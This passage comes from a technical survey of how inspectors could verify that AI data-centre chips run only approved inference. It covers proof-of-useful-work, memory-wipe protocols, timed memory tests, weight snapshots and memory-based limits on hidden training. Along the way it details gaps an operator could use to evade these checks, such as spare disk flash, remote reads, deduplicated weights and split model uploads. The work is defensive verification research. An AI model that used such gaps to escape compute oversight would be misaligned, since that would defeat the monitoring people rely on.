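Outside customers could supply the matrices to be multiplied. *SEDULity* (2025), a proposal for blockchains that perform machine learning, sketches this approach but notes that downloading the matrices may take longer than multiplying them. Two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices with one byte per entry would take about six hours to download over a link limited to 100 kilobytes a second. An H100 could multiply them in a fraction of a second.

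Basu also suggests cryptographic commitments signed by whoever trained the model. These would suit an inspection, where the prover has already declared a model and a network tap can establish the record of requests. No published protocol seems to combine such commitments with cuPOW and recorded requests, so the design that follows is untested and based on analysis of how the parts might fit together.

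Before the inspection period, the prover would commit to a hash of every weight matrix in the approved model. Komargodski and colleagues already suggest hashing known weights in advance to save time. The other matrix in each multiplication comes from the recorded tokens of customers' requests in the model's first layer, and from the previous layer's output in each later layer. The weights and the requests therefore determine every matrix that the declared work should involve. A winning block would count only once, and only if both its matrices matched the expected ones.

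To check the match, inspectors would sample some winning blocks and re-run the requests behind them as far as the relevant layer. They would also need to know which requests the chip had processed together, because these share a matrix.

This approach still relies on re-execution, but the proof would add evidence about how much work the prover did. A re-run can show that an answer is correct but not how much computation the prover used to get it, so inspectors have to estimate the speed of the prover's software. If the cuPOW conjecture holds in its strict form, the prover can produce the running totals only by doing the multiplications that the inspectors have counted. Faster software could finish the multiplications sooner but could no longer reduce their number. The fresh seed would also show that the prover did them during the inspection period.

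However, the prover would lose some legitimate ways to save work, such as reusing stored results when many prompts begin with the same text. Removing the noise exactly also requires exact arithmetic, but chips round the numbers most models use.

The proof also would not identify the machine that did the work. Basu's mining program ran on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, an ordinary server processor and an Apple chip. A request is only a few kilobytes long, so another site with a copy of the weights could do the work without exchanging much data. The inspectors would have to ensure that every message through the tap belonged to a declared request, and that no other connection existed.

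### Rewarding work and ruling it out

A blockchain doesn't need most of these conditions. If a miner uses half its chips for something else, it earns half as many coins, and the other miners have no reason to object. An inspector, however, needs to know what those chips were doing. A blockchain also benefits from extra work from any machine, and pays for it. Basu estimates that demand from Pearl's miners raised rental prices for cheaper GPUs by 23%, after allowing for the general rise in prices.

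Inspectors have to compare the number of wins with the most that the declared chips could have achieved, which depends on the software. On the same model of graphics card, Basu's program ran at 87% of the speed of the leading commercial one. Inspectors who took Basu's program as the limit would have underestimated the card's capacity by about 13%, which is more than the 5% they hope to leave unaccounted for.

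Useful work also can't fill capacity the workload leaves idle. If inference uses 30% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, its multiplications can account for at most that 30%. The prover could fill some of the rest by running additional prompts through the approved model, until the chip runs out of memory for their working data. These prompts would satisfy job binding, but nobody would want the answers. The verifier could supply the prompts, so the prover would have little chance of using the answers to train another model.

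## Proving that memory has been overwritten

Idle memory is easier to fill than idle arithmetic units, because random numbers are enough to fill memory, while useful work for the arithmetic units is hard to find. A verifier can have the prover overwrite everything stored in its machines with data the verifier chooses, check that the data is there, and then let the prover reload the approved model. This erases any weights or intermediate results that a hidden training run had built up.

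*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes and limiting how fast data can enter the servers. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 3-gigabyte piece of a model would take more than eight hours to reach a rack, so frequent wipes would delete it long before it had fully arrived. Clymer thinks that wipes at this rate would probably make training with current algorithms impractical, even if the other checks were slightly imperfect.

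A wipe clears memory only at one moment. The servers soon return to normal use, and the verifier gets no new evidence about what they compute. Wipes are therefore effective against hidden jobs that need to accumulate state over time, such as training.

### Filling the memory and asking for it back

In a proof of secure erasure, the prover fills every memory location with random data, which can't be compressed. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations, with a strict time limit on each answer. If the data were all zeros, the prover could remember that fact and use the space for something else. With random data, the prover can't store anything else without discarding some of the data. The time limit prevents it from recomputing the missing data or fetching it from another machine.

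*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a device with 100 kilobytes of memory, 6 of which hold malware that the prover wants to keep. The prover can answer each question with probability 0.94, so 112 questions reduce its chance of passing to one in a thousand.

AI clusters require a much stricter test. Clymer wants to rule out a hidden model of 1 gigabyte on 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each. The model would take up 0.005% of their memory, so keeping the chance of missing it at one in a thousand takes about 133,000 questions. At a millisecond each, they would take a little over two minutes one after another, or just over a second if the verifier split them among the 100 chips and ran them in parallel. Filling the memory takes longer than asking the questions.

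### From sending the data to growing it from a seed

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the idea to a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik for clearing malware from cheap devices before installing new software. The verifier sent the device as much random data as its memory could hold. The device returned a checksum whose key was the last few bits it received, so it couldn't start on the checksum until all the data had arrived. Perito and Tsudik gave only an informal argument that the protocol was secure, and sending that much data was slow.

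In 2011, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs removed the need to send the data. Their verifier sends a short seed, which the device expands until it fills the memory. They proved the method secure, but the computation grows with the square of the memory size. In 2014, Karvelas and Kiayias made the computation grow almost in proportion to the memory size, but with a much weaker guarantee. Passing their test proves only that a device has erased 1/32 of its memory.

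These protocols all assumed that the device was cut off from the world during the test, since otherwise another computer could answer for it. In *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, Trujillo-Rasua (2019) questioned whether full isolation was necessary and proposed a protocol that times the answers to check that they came from nearby. The analysis used an abstract model that doesn't give the probability that a device could cheat successfully. Bursuc and colleagues supplied such probabilities. They assume that any outside helper is too far away to answer before the deadline, and they prove limits on how much memory a device can keep while still passing.

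Gil-Pons and colleagues built seven of these protocols and ran them on three microcontrollers, erasing between 2 and 8 kilobytes. No protocol was best in every test. On the fastest device, erasing 8 kilobytes took between 1.3 and 29.7 seconds, depending on the protocol. The 2011 protocol took only 1.9 seconds despite its poor scaling, but that result doesn't carry over to a data centre. A memory of 130 gigabytes is about 16 million times larger than 8 kilobytes, so a method whose computation grows with the square of the memory size would need over 200 trillion times as much computation.

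The team limited the newer protocols to 71 questions, enough to guarantee that a device had erased 90% of its memory, because guaranteeing 99% would have taken hundreds and been too slow over Bluetooth. A data-centre network can carry many thousands of questions.

### Why the labels form a graph

If the data filling memory is generated from a seed, regenerating any deleted part must take longer than the time allowed for an answer. A chain of labels, each the hash of the one before, is the simplest design, but its labels can be regenerated too quickly. A prover who keeps every tenth label can rebuild any of the others with at most nine hashes, which takes a modern processor well under a microsecond. The prover could therefore free 90% of the memory and still answer on time.

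Bursuc and colleagues arrange the labels in a graph instead, as in proofs of space. The label of node n is

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ)),

where H is a hash function and p₁ to pₖ are the node's parents, meaning the nodes it depends on. Only some labels end up in memory. The rest are scaffolding, which the prover computes on the way and then overwrites.

The graph has to stay deep even if the prover chooses carefully which labels to store. Suppose m labels should fill the memory, and a cheating prover stores only s labels from anywhere in the graph. The graph is (m, γ)-depth-robust if, whichever s labels the prover stores, at least m − s of the required labels each lie at the end of a path of at least γ unstored nodes. Each hash along the path needs the result of the previous one, so the prover can't speed up the computation by adding processors.

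Let q be the number of hashes the prover can compute before the deadline. If q is less than γ, the prover can't rebuild those labels in time, and it passes r random questions with probability at most

(s/m)ʳ,

plus a negligible allowance for luck. The prover also has to build the graph almost entirely inside the memory it is filling, because any separate working space would escape the wipe. Bursuc and colleagues designed a family of graphs that meets both conditions.

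The bound assumes that the prover may store anything but never guesses, meaning it computes hashes only for genuine labels and gives only correct answers. Without this assumption the bound is much looser, because the proof has to allow the prover log₂ m + log₂ q bits of free information about each label. For 130 gigabytes of 256-bit labels and a deadline of a millisecond, this is about 47 bits per label. The theorem then gives no protection against a prover who hides less than about 18% of the memory, which is thousands of times the 0.005% target. This is a gap in the proof rather than a known way to cheat. Bursuc and colleagues call the restricted prover plausible and leave closing the gap to future work.

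### Amodo Design's experiments

Amodo Design tried the graph method on larger machines in 2026, beginning with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. The engineers built the eraser into the core of a stripped-down Linux system without display drivers, and loaded it over the network. It overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's 2 gigabytes of memory and all of an attached solid-state disk. The hardest part was deciding which memory to leave alone, because the machine crashes if the eraser overwrites its own operating system.

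The team then moved to a server with Nvidia H200 chips and a 32-core AMD processor. It measured several hash functions on short inputs and chose BLAKE3 for the GPU's memory and a function built from AES encryption for the processor's memory and the disks. Each function is fast on one kind of chip and slow on the other, so neither chip can easily rebuild the other's labels.

The AES function needs more study. The security proof requires a hash that behaves like a random function even for someone who knows exactly how it works. The usual arguments for codes built from AES assume a secret key, but the prover has to know the key to fill its memory.

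Speed was the main problem. The engineers considered 130 GiB of memory (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte). It holds about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each, close to 2³². According to Bursuc and colleagues, a graph for 2ᵏ labels takes about

(k² + k + 3) × 2ᵏ⁺¹

hashes. For k = 32 this is 9.1 trillion, or more than 2,000 hashes for every label that stays in memory. At the measured rate of 40.9 million hashes a second, the fill would take about 61 hours. Amodo Design had at first published faster times, but those results left out part of the requirement that only hard-to-rebuild labels may count.

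One graph of that size is far deeper than necessary. The engineers assumed a deadline of 1 millisecond, in which the processor can compute 40,900 hashes. So γ must exceed 40,900, and since the construction requires a power of two, they chose 65,536. They could then divide the memory into chunks of 65,536 labels, or 2 MiB, and give each chunk its own graph. Bursuc and colleagues had proved that separate graphs can be combined without reducing their depth.

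With k = 16, the formula gives 550 hashes per label, about a quarter of the earlier figure. The chunks are also independent, so many processor cores can work on them at once. The GPU used chunks with a γ of 32,768. Amodo Design scaled up the speeds measured on the H200 server to estimate that wiping one compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, excluding its disks, would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes. It hasn't run the wipe on a GB200.

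The safety margin in this calculation is small. A processor that hashed 61% faster than the one tested could compute more than 65,536 hashes within the deadline. But widening the margin requires little extra computation, because doubling γ raises the number of hashes per label by only about 12%.

Chunks also reduce the verifier's work, because to know the right answers it only has to compute the graphs for the chunks it will ask about. If the memory of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each is divided into chunks of the GPU's size, 133,000 questions would involve less than 1% of the chunks. The verifier can compute the labels for those chunks beforehand or while the prover is filling its memory.

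### Disks

Including disks raises the estimated time to overwrite a GB200 system from 43 minutes to more than 24 hours. Amodo Design tested a 1-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second. It wrote about the first 12 GiB to a fast cache at that speed, then slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB a second. Filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At the same rate, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take about a day.

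Writing to several drives at once should make the fill faster. If the 15 terabytes were spread evenly over eight drives like the one tested, and nothing else slowed them down, the fill would take about three hours. Amodo Design plans to test whether parallel writing works and expects newer drives to sustain higher speeds, but it still considers the volume of disk space the main constraint.

### Memory that a wipe can't reach

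Ordinary programs can't write to every location in a computer. The operating system gives each program virtual addresses, decides which physical memory they refer to, and may move data to disk when memory runs short. An eraser therefore has to run with the operating system's privileges, and it still has to leave drivers, keys and its own code intact. Some memory is accessible only to a device's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Clymer gave this as one reason why wipes might prove impractical.

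Amodo Design expects that a minimal version of Linux could reduce the memory left unwiped to less than 1 GiB in total. Whether that is small enough depends on how many machines the total covers. If it covers all 100 chips in Clymer's example, it is roughly the size of the model that the wipe should exclude. But a GB200 tray has only four GPUs and runs its own operating system, so 100 chips would need 25 trays. If each tray left 1 GiB unwiped, the total would be about 27 gigabytes, or 0.14% of the chips' high-bandwidth memory. Much of this would contain ordinary drivers, but the verifier could not confirm that from the wipe alone.

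A much larger figure, more than 100 terabytes left unwiped in a full rack, has also circulated. It appears to refer to the solid-state drives, which contain more flash memory than they report because they need spare cells to replace worn ones. The computer can't normally write to these spare cells. On this reading, Amodo Design's table of the memory in a GB200 lists the unwipeable part for each device, and the spare flash across a rack adds up to about 110 terabytes. That would be over a fifth of the 500 terabytes of memory and storage that Amodo Design assumes for a rack.

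The two figures are compatible because the lower one covers the space that software has to occupy, while the higher one covers the spare flash that drives keep in reserve. An honest prover would never use the spare flash, but a government might be able to reach it by rewriting a drive's firmware, and the protocol is meant to work without the verifier having to trust the hardware. No wipe of this kind can come near 0.005% while the disks stay in the rack. If they are removed, the remaining problem is a few gigabytes of system software.

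Network switches have memory too. Amodo Design lists them as an open problem.

### Wiping everything at once

If inspectors wiped one disk and then the next, data could move from the second disk to the first before the second was wiped. The same applies to trays joined by fast links. The prover therefore has to fill all connected memory before the questions start and keep it full until they end.

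Amodo Design's deadline of 1 millisecond makes this condition stricter. It is short enough to prevent recomputation, but in a millisecond a signal can travel through about 100 kilometres of optical fibre and back. Reading the memory of another server in the same building takes only one or two microseconds, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Inside a data centre, the verifier therefore can't assume that outside helpers are too far away to answer in time. Cankaya concludes that the verifier has to rule out such remote reads by measuring response times precisely enough or by physically disconnecting the machines.

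A data centre does not have to shut down completely to wipe its memory. If each rack can receive only 100 kilobytes a second, the operator could disconnect and wipe the racks in turn. A wiped rack could receive hidden data back from its neighbours, but only at that rate.

### How often the servers could stop

A 43-minute wipe once a day would keep a server out of use for 3% of the time. Total downtime would be longer, because the operator also has to start the minimal system, answer the questions, restore the normal software and reload the model. An operator might still accept this downtime, but a daily wipe leaves a whole day for hidden data to arrive.

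For each interval between wipes, the second column of the table gives the most data that could enter a rack at 100 kilobytes a second, and the last column gives the time available for each wipe if total downtime is to stay at 3%.

| One wipe every | Largest hidden upload | Downtime with a 43-minute wipe | Time per wipe for 3% downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8.6 GB | 3% | 43 minutes |
| 8 hours | 2.9 GB | 9% | 14 minutes |
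| 1 hour | 360 MB | 72% | 1.8 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 30 MB | Impossible | 9 seconds |

Wiping every eight hours would be just often enough to stop a 3-gigabyte piece of a model from arriving whole, and would take up 9% of the servers' time. Clymer asks for shorter intervals because developers might divide models into smaller pieces. One published method splits a model into 32 independent parts, which would make each part of a 100-gigabyte model about 3 gigabytes. Each part would have to be about 5 megabytes to fit through the link in a minute, so the model would have to be split into 20,000 parts. Clymer knows of no work that has done this while keeping the model's performance high, but sees no strong reason why it must be impossible.

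Faster hashing alone won't bring the wipe down to seconds. Amodo Design calls its 1-millisecond deadline a safe overestimate, since reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and good network equipment adds only microseconds. If the verifier could enforce a 10-microsecond deadline, the processor could compute only 409 hashes in time, so chunks of 512 labels would be enough. Each label would then take 186 hashes instead of 550. If hashing accounts for nearly all of the 43 minutes, the wipe would still take about 15 minutes.

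### Disks outside the rack and data over fast links

Moving the disks out of the racks would solve the worst part of the problem. Chips that serve a language model need storage mainly to load its weights, and these could come over the network after each wipe. Clymer proposes a fast channel that carries only approved models and doesn't count towards the bandwidth limit. The storage servers would need their own checks, but they could hold customers' files and approved weights without stopping for a daily wipe. Amodo Design plans to study how to design a data centre with separate storage.

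For the memory that remains, the verifier could return to the 2010 method and send the random data itself. Amodo Design rejected this because a standard link of 400 gigabits a second would take two to three hours to deliver 500 terabytes to a rack, but most of that data is for disks. The same kind of link could fill 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in about four seconds, and AI servers often have one such link for each GPU. Servers normally use these links to exchange data during training, so under an agreement that banned training, the links could be connected to the verifier's machines instead.

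The verifier would have to send different data to every chip, since otherwise one copy could be used to answer for all of them. Filling 100 chips at once would mean sending 5 terabytes a second, which would take a bank of servers. The verifier can generate the data from a secret key and regenerate any part of it later, so it doesn't need to store what it sends.

Sending the data also makes the proof stronger. The prover has no seed from which to rebuild a missing block, so the verifier doesn't need a graph or an estimate of how fast the prover can hash. Bursuc and colleagues proved a bound for this version that holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, if the data is truly random. The bound falls short of the full memory by only about one bit per block. With 64-kilobyte blocks, this is about 0.0002% of the memory, which is well within the 0.005% target, and the bound doesn't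 assume that the prover never guesses. If the data is generated from a secret key, the guarantee also depends on the cipher.

Wiping memory every five minutes would still be very difficult with a fill of several seconds, because the ordinary memory also has to be filled and the servers then have to restart. An hourly wipe looks more realistic, since it allows just under two minutes for the whole procedure. No one has demonstrated either schedule on an AI server.

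Inspectors could also switch off the rack, which clears HBM and DRAM without a fill because both need power to keep their contents. The verifier would have to make sure that nothing inside had a battery, and wait for the contents to fade, which can take a while, especially in cold chips. Disks and firmware memory keep their data without power, so this method too works best when the disks are kept elsewhere.

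Amodo Design is also considering partial or cumulative wipes, in which the prover would overwrite only some of the memory at a time. The prover would have to leave each filled region untouched until it had filled the rest, so that hidden data could not be moved into space the verifier had already checked. The server could keep working in the meantime, but with less and less memory.

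## Testing the memory of a running server

A server can't serve customers during a memory wipe. A less disruptive approach is to test the memory while the approved model keeps running. In the simplest version, the prover reserves part of each chip's memory for data the verifier has chosen, and the verifier checks at random times that the data is still there.

### A reserved block of random data

Monfared and colleagues built a residency test of this kind alongside their compute probes. The prover first loads a large block of random data into the chip's HBM. Later, the verifier sends a batch of fresh random numbers, and the chip has until a deadline to return a hash that depends on both those numbers and the stored data.

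To compute the hash, the chip first scrambles the stored data with a keyed hash function. It then runs many copies of Argon2id, mixing the stored data into every block. Argon2id's later reads depend on the results of earlier ones, so the chip can't fetch everything it needs in advance. Finally, it condenses the results into one short hash, which the verifier checks.

If the prover has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory, the chip has to fetch it over PCIe, the link between the chip and the rest of the server. This adds a delay of roughly S/B, where S is the amount of data fetched and B is the speed of the link.

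The team ran 550 trials of this test on an H100 with 60 gigabytes of challenge data. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in ordinary memory than when it was in HBM, so the two cases were easy to tell apart. The team could still tell them apart when it ran the test remotely, and when the chip had recently read the data, which sped up its answers.

The team then ran language models of several sizes alongside the test. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit in HBM together with the challenge data, so part of the data spilled into ordinary memory. The answers were visibly slower than with the smaller models.

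The test takes little of the chip's time because each challenge requires only one short burst of hashes. But the test data occupies 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory, leaving only 20 for the approved model. Monfared and colleagues regard the lost memory as a deterrent, since anyone who keeps the data in place has to run a large hidden model more slowly. An approved model that needs the space would slow down too. The negligible loss of speed they measured applies only when the model fits in the remaining memory.

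### Small displacements, rare errors and random timing

A hidden job might need much less than 60 gigabytes. If the delay is proportional to the amount of data moved, displacing 3 gigabytes of the block would add about 18 milliseconds, and displacing 1 gigabyte would add about 6. The verifier can detect such a delay only if it is larger than the variation from other causes. Delays on a long-distance connection can vary by several milliseconds, so a test for small displacements needs a timer close to the chip.

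As with the compute probes, Monfared and colleagues did not calculate error rates. Even if a pass mark had classified all 550 trials correctly, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. If each chip received an average of one challenge a minute, 10,000 chips would receive 14.4 million a day, and a 0.5% error rate would produce 72,000 false alarms a day. The verifier could wait for several slow answers in a row before raising an alarm, but this helps only if the slow answers have independent causes.

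The team sent each challenge after a uniformly random wait of between zero and 120 seconds. A displacement that lasts two minutes is therefore certain to overlap with a challenge, and a shorter one may too. If the data were missing for the first ten seconds after every challenge, the next challenge would arrive during that time with probability 10/120, or about 8%, and the verifier would notice after about twelve minutes on average.

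Inspectors also have to be able to tell from the timing which chip holds the data. Monfared and colleagues tried scrambling the challenge data with a fingerprint based on rounding errors, which differ between GPU models. This can distinguish an H100 from another type of chip but not from another H100. The team does not consider it a secure way to tie an answer to a chip, so inspectors need better evidence of where the data is.

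### Present data and absent space

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes memory challenges as an optional addition to network taps. In Cankaya's design, inspectors can use the challenges to show that declared data is present or that no memory is free.

To check that data is present, the verifier asks for random pieces of what the prover claims to hold, such as the approved model's weights. A correct answer within the deadline is evidence that the data is in memory. But a chip with 192 gigabytes of memory can hold a 100-gigabyte model, answer every request for pieces of it, and still have 92 gigabytes for something else.

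To show that no memory is free, the verifier needs to know the machine's total capacity and have the prover fill all of it with known data. Cankaya would fill it with random noise, as in a wipe, which again means stopping the service.

Cankaya lists four ways the prover might try to pass without holding the data: storing it elsewhere, recomputing it on demand, having another machine do the computation, and disabling the checker. Response time is the main evidence of whether the prover is evading the test, so a device controlled by the verifier has to measure it. A modified network tap could do this in some designs, since taps already record precise times.

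### Response-time domains

How precisely the verifier can locate data depends on the machines and the position of the timing device, or probe. Cankaya describes this in terms of response-time domains, which are sets of memory locations whose response times are too close together for the probe to tell apart. A quick answer shows only that the data is somewhere in the domain.

Reading a server's own DRAM takes about 70–200 nanoseconds. Fetching data from another server's memory over a fast network takes 1,000–2,000 nanoseconds, and reading from even a very fast solid-state disk takes about 3,000. A probe at the server's network port also picks up timing variation from the network card, which ranges from tens to a few hundred nanoseconds with tuned software. Cankaya estimates that the delay from a remote read is about ten times this variation, so the probe should distinguish local memory from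 remote.

If the same probe were behind several switches whose delays varied by a few thousand nanoseconds, the arrival times of local and remote answers would overlap, so the two servers would belong to one domain. With the 1-millisecond deadline that Amodo Design assumed for its wipes, the domain could include every server in the building.

The verifier can make the differences larger by requiring the chip to read a lot of data, as the residency test does. The table gives rough times for an H100 to read 60 gigabytes over each link, based on the link's nominal speed.

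| Location of the data | Speed | Time to read 60 GB |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 0.02 seconds |
| Another chip in the server, over NVLink | 450 GB/s | 0.13 seconds |
| The server's DRAM, over PCIe | 60 GB/s | 1 second |
| Another server, over a 400-gigabit link | 50 GB/s | 1.2 seconds |

Monfared and colleagues compared only HBM and DRAM. The gap between the two was just over a third of a second, which may mean that each challenge read only part of the data. Data on a neighbouring chip would be much harder to detect, because NVLink is more than seven times as fast as PCIe. The faster the links between chips, the more precise the verifier's probe must be to tell their memories apart.

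The verifier doesn't need to tell apart the chips in a group joined by NVLink if known data fills the whole group's memory at once, as in a wipe, because it doesn't matter which chip responds. The verifier could then use one probe per group, which Cankaya expects to cost far less than the chips. A probe for every server would be expensive. Cankaya knows of no experiment in which a timing probe on a network distinguished one server's memory from another's.

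### Earlier timing tests

Older tests of this kind also placed the timer close to the memory. Memory-printing, a 2010 technique for detecting malware on phones, filled the phone's free working memory so that any hidden program had to use slower flash storage. Cankaya notes that its designers preferred to time the answers from the SIM card because delays on the phone network varied too much.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022; presented at a USENIX conference in 2023) brought timing tests to data-centre GPUs. The system is designed to ensure that an A100 runs a program without tampering, even if malicious software controls the rest of the server. The GPU first computes a checksum of the checking program's own code, which occupies all the chip's processing units and as many registers (its fastest memory) as possible. If an altered program needs more registers than are available,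 its data spills into memory that takes 30 clock cycles to read instead of 4, and the answer arrives late.

An enclave protected by Intel's SGX technology times the answers. It runs on the server's own processor, about 500 nanoseconds from the GPU, and this short delay makes precise timing possible. But the verifier has to trust both the enclave and the GPU's hardware. The verifier also has to know the chip's exact model, number of cores and clock speed, and the checksum program has to be the fastest possible. An inspector can't assume all this about a rival state's data centre. SAGE also needs almost the whole chip while it computes the checksum, so it is better suited to a check just before a program starts than to continuous checks.

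*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) moves the timer outside the machine. According to Cankaya, a trusted microcontroller times the device's answers over a dedicated link, and the test forces any extra program out of the chip's own memory into slower off-chip memory. The link's delay must vary by less than a microsecond, so the microcontroller still has to be next to the device.

### Snapshots of a model's weights

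Inspectors could also have the chip record its own memory for them to examine later. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that a chip's firmware pause the chip at random moments, copy the model weights in its HBM to storage that the prover controls, and save a hash of the weights for inspectors. The moments have to be random because a prover who could predict them could load different weights just beforehand.

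Training keeps changing the weights, so each snapshot identifies one point in a particular run. The prover would have to explain every snapshot with a record of the training that led to it. Each chip can take snapshots rarely, because a large run uses many chips. In one of Shavit's examples, a company owns 100,000 chips, and each takes a snapshot every ten days on average. If a run used twice a limit of about 10²⁵ operations, inspecting about 770 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching it within 30 days of its end.

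The design depends on firmware signed by the manufacturer and on physical inspections to detect tampering. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory, and distinguish a training run from other work such as climate modelling. Shavit considered inference easier to handle, because inspectors could check a finished model's weights in a similar way.

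Later proposals would use separate hardware for the recording. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "guarantee processors" that issue receipts for the data a chip has processed and how. Petrie, in *Guaranteeable Memory*, proposes a small open-source chip beneath the HBM stacks, where it could monitor all memory traffic and authenticate snapshots without relying on the main processor. This part would have to be built into the AI chip during manufacture, so the design does not help inspectors at an existing data centre.

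### Weights, cache and filler

For existing chips, the verifier would need to ask timed questions that cover the whole memory while the model runs. No one seems to have published such a test. One of the open research questions Cankaya lists is a protocol that handles enough types of data to let the prover work mostly as normal. The main elements of such a protocol can be worked out from existing proposals, but the combination is untested.

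Clymer gives the example of a rack with 100 chips of 192 gigabytes each, or 19.2 terabytes in total. If the approved model's weights take up 1 terabyte and are spread over ten chips, the rack holds ten copies, which occupy 10 terabytes. At a busy time, working data for customers' requests might take up another 8 terabytes, leaving 1.2 terabytes to fill.

The weights are the easiest part to check. As *CloakLM* (2026) explains, a server loads them into HBM when the service starts, usually in large continuous regions, and never changes them. The prover can therefore commit to a hash of every block in advance. To keep the weights secret, a tap could send the verifier only hashes of the answers to its questions. The sealed auditing environment that Cankaya proposes for checking requests could later compare the answers with the approved weights.

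Duplicate data complicates this check. *gKSM* (2026) describes software that finds identical 2-megabyte pages of GPU memory and merges them. The ten copies of the model contain only 1 terabyte of distinct data. If all ten were in one response-time domain, the prover could answer every question from a single copy, leaving 9 terabytes, or 47% of the rack's memory, unproven. The verifier therefore has to count only distinct data within each domain, or question all the copies at once about so much data that the prover could not answer in time from one copy. Compressible weights cause a similar problem. If the prover could store them in 10% less space and still answer on time, it would free 1 terabyte across the ten copies.

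The working data is mostly a cache of numbers that the model calculates for each token of a conversation and reuses for every later token. In a model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, the cache takes about 330 kilobytes per token, or 2 gigabytes for a request of 6,000 tokens. The rack's 8 terabytes would hold the caches for about 4,000 such requests.

The cache changes constantly, so the verifier can't know its contents in advance, but inspectors can recalculate them later from the weights and the recorded request. The prover would commit to a list of what each part of memory held at the time of the challenge and return the requested piece before the deadline. The auditing environment would then re-run the request up to the token the server had reached at that time and compare the result with the returned piece. The re-run must reproduce the original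 computation exactly, which MIRI's emulator has done for the attention part of a small model, the part that produces the cached numbers.

The deadline has to be too short for the prover to recalculate missing entries. In the first layer, each entry depends only on its own token and position, so a chip can rebuild it in microseconds. This layer makes up just over 1% of the cache in an 80-layer model. Entries in later layers also depend on earlier tokens, and rebuilding them takes much longer if the prover has deleted the layers below. The verifier also has to allow for requests that begin with the same text, because the software may store the cache for that text only once.

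Random filler would take up the remaining space. The server would overwrite some of it as the cache grew and add more as the cache shrank. If the cache fell from 8 terabytes to 4 over three hours in the evening, the rack would need 4 terabytes of new filler, or about 370 megabytes a second. The verifier could easily send this over a dedicated fast link, but not over a connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second. The chips could also generate the filler with the label graph designed for wipes, which would take some computing time.

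Much of this filler may be unnecessary. If the server leaves a finished request's cache in place until another request needs the space, inspectors can check the old entries in the same way as new ones. Anything that changes too quickly to check, such as the results of a calculation in progress, would still be unaccounted for, as would the operating system and drivers.

A live test takes much less computation at a 5% target than at the 0.005% that Clymer wants for wipes. To detect with 95% confidence that 5% of the data is missing, the verifier needs about 60 questions, of which about 25 would concern the cache and require a re-run. At 0.005%, reducing the chance of a miss to one in a thousand takes 133,000 questions, which would involve nearly all 4,000 cached requests. Scaling up MIRI's estimate suggests that re-running them for a single test of one rack would take about forty ordinary server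 processors a whole day, and more for a larger model. Wipes don't require re-runs because the verifier already knows what should be in memory.

### Free memory and usable computation

A limit on memory does not by itself limit computation. Clymer's 95% target would leave up to 960 gigabytes of the example rack's memory unaccounted for. A hidden 100-gigabyte model spread over all 100 chips would then have up to 860 gigabytes for its cache, enough to handle about 440 requests of 6,000 tokens at once. With the whole rack's memory, the model could handle about 9,700.

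Output would fall much less than these figures suggest. For each new token, the chips have to read the weights and cache from memory. At 8 terabytes a second, which is typical of chips with this much memory, reading all 192 gigabytes takes 24 milliseconds, while reading 9.6 gigabytes takes 1.2 milliseconds. With the whole memory, the model could produce 9,700 tokens every 24 milliseconds, or about 400,000 a second. With a twentieth of the memory, it could produce 440 tokens every 1.2 milliseconds, or about 365,000 a second.

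So 5% of the memory could support about 90% of the output if the hidden model had the chips to itself. This estimate ignores the time the chips spend exchanging data, which would slow the smaller version more. But the approved model would also be using the chips, so the hidden one would get only the remaining memory bandwidth and arithmetic capacity. A 95% proof of memory doesn't show how much of either is left.

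Some work needs hardly any memory. Two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of one-byte numbers take up 34 megabytes, but multiplying them takes 137 billion operations. An H100 needs about six times as long to do that arithmetic as to read the matrices from HBM. Training needs more memory. At the common 16 bytes per weight, 960 gigabytes could hold the training state of a model with up to 60 billion weights, not counting intermediate results. But the hidden work that most concerns Clymer is inference used to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

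A memory limit stops hidden inference only if the remaining space is too small for a useful model, and the limit has to cover the servers' ordinary memory (DRAM) too. If the 100-gigabyte model were stored in DRAM, each chip could fetch its 1-gigabyte share over PCIe in about 17 milliseconds and use it to process many requests at once.

Memory tests can still help to account for computation. Cankaya would use their results to simulate how many tokens the cluster should deliver. In the example, the weights and cache occupy 18 terabytes, which the 100 chips can read in about 22.5 milliseconds. If all 4,000 requests are active and each gains one token every time the chips read this data, the rack should deliver about 180,000 tokens a second. If the tap records only 90,000, the memory was idle for up to half the time, and the prover has to explain why.

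## A cryptographic definition of running nothing else

Memory wipes and live memory tests limit what a hidden job can store, but they don't come with an exact definition of the computations they exclude. *Notes on software-based compute-usage verification*, a research note from December 2025, tries to give one. Its author developed the ideas with Nathan Sheffield, an expert on catalytic computation (computing with memory that is already full), but warns that Sheffield has not checked the note and that it probably contains major errors.

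The author asks whether a chip owner can prove cryptographically that the chips are doing little besides one permitted computation, such as inference on Meta's open model Llama 3.3-70B. The author assumes any amount of this inference is harmless, but concedes this could be false, for example if the model's answers were good training data for a stronger model.

### Three models of the prover's machine

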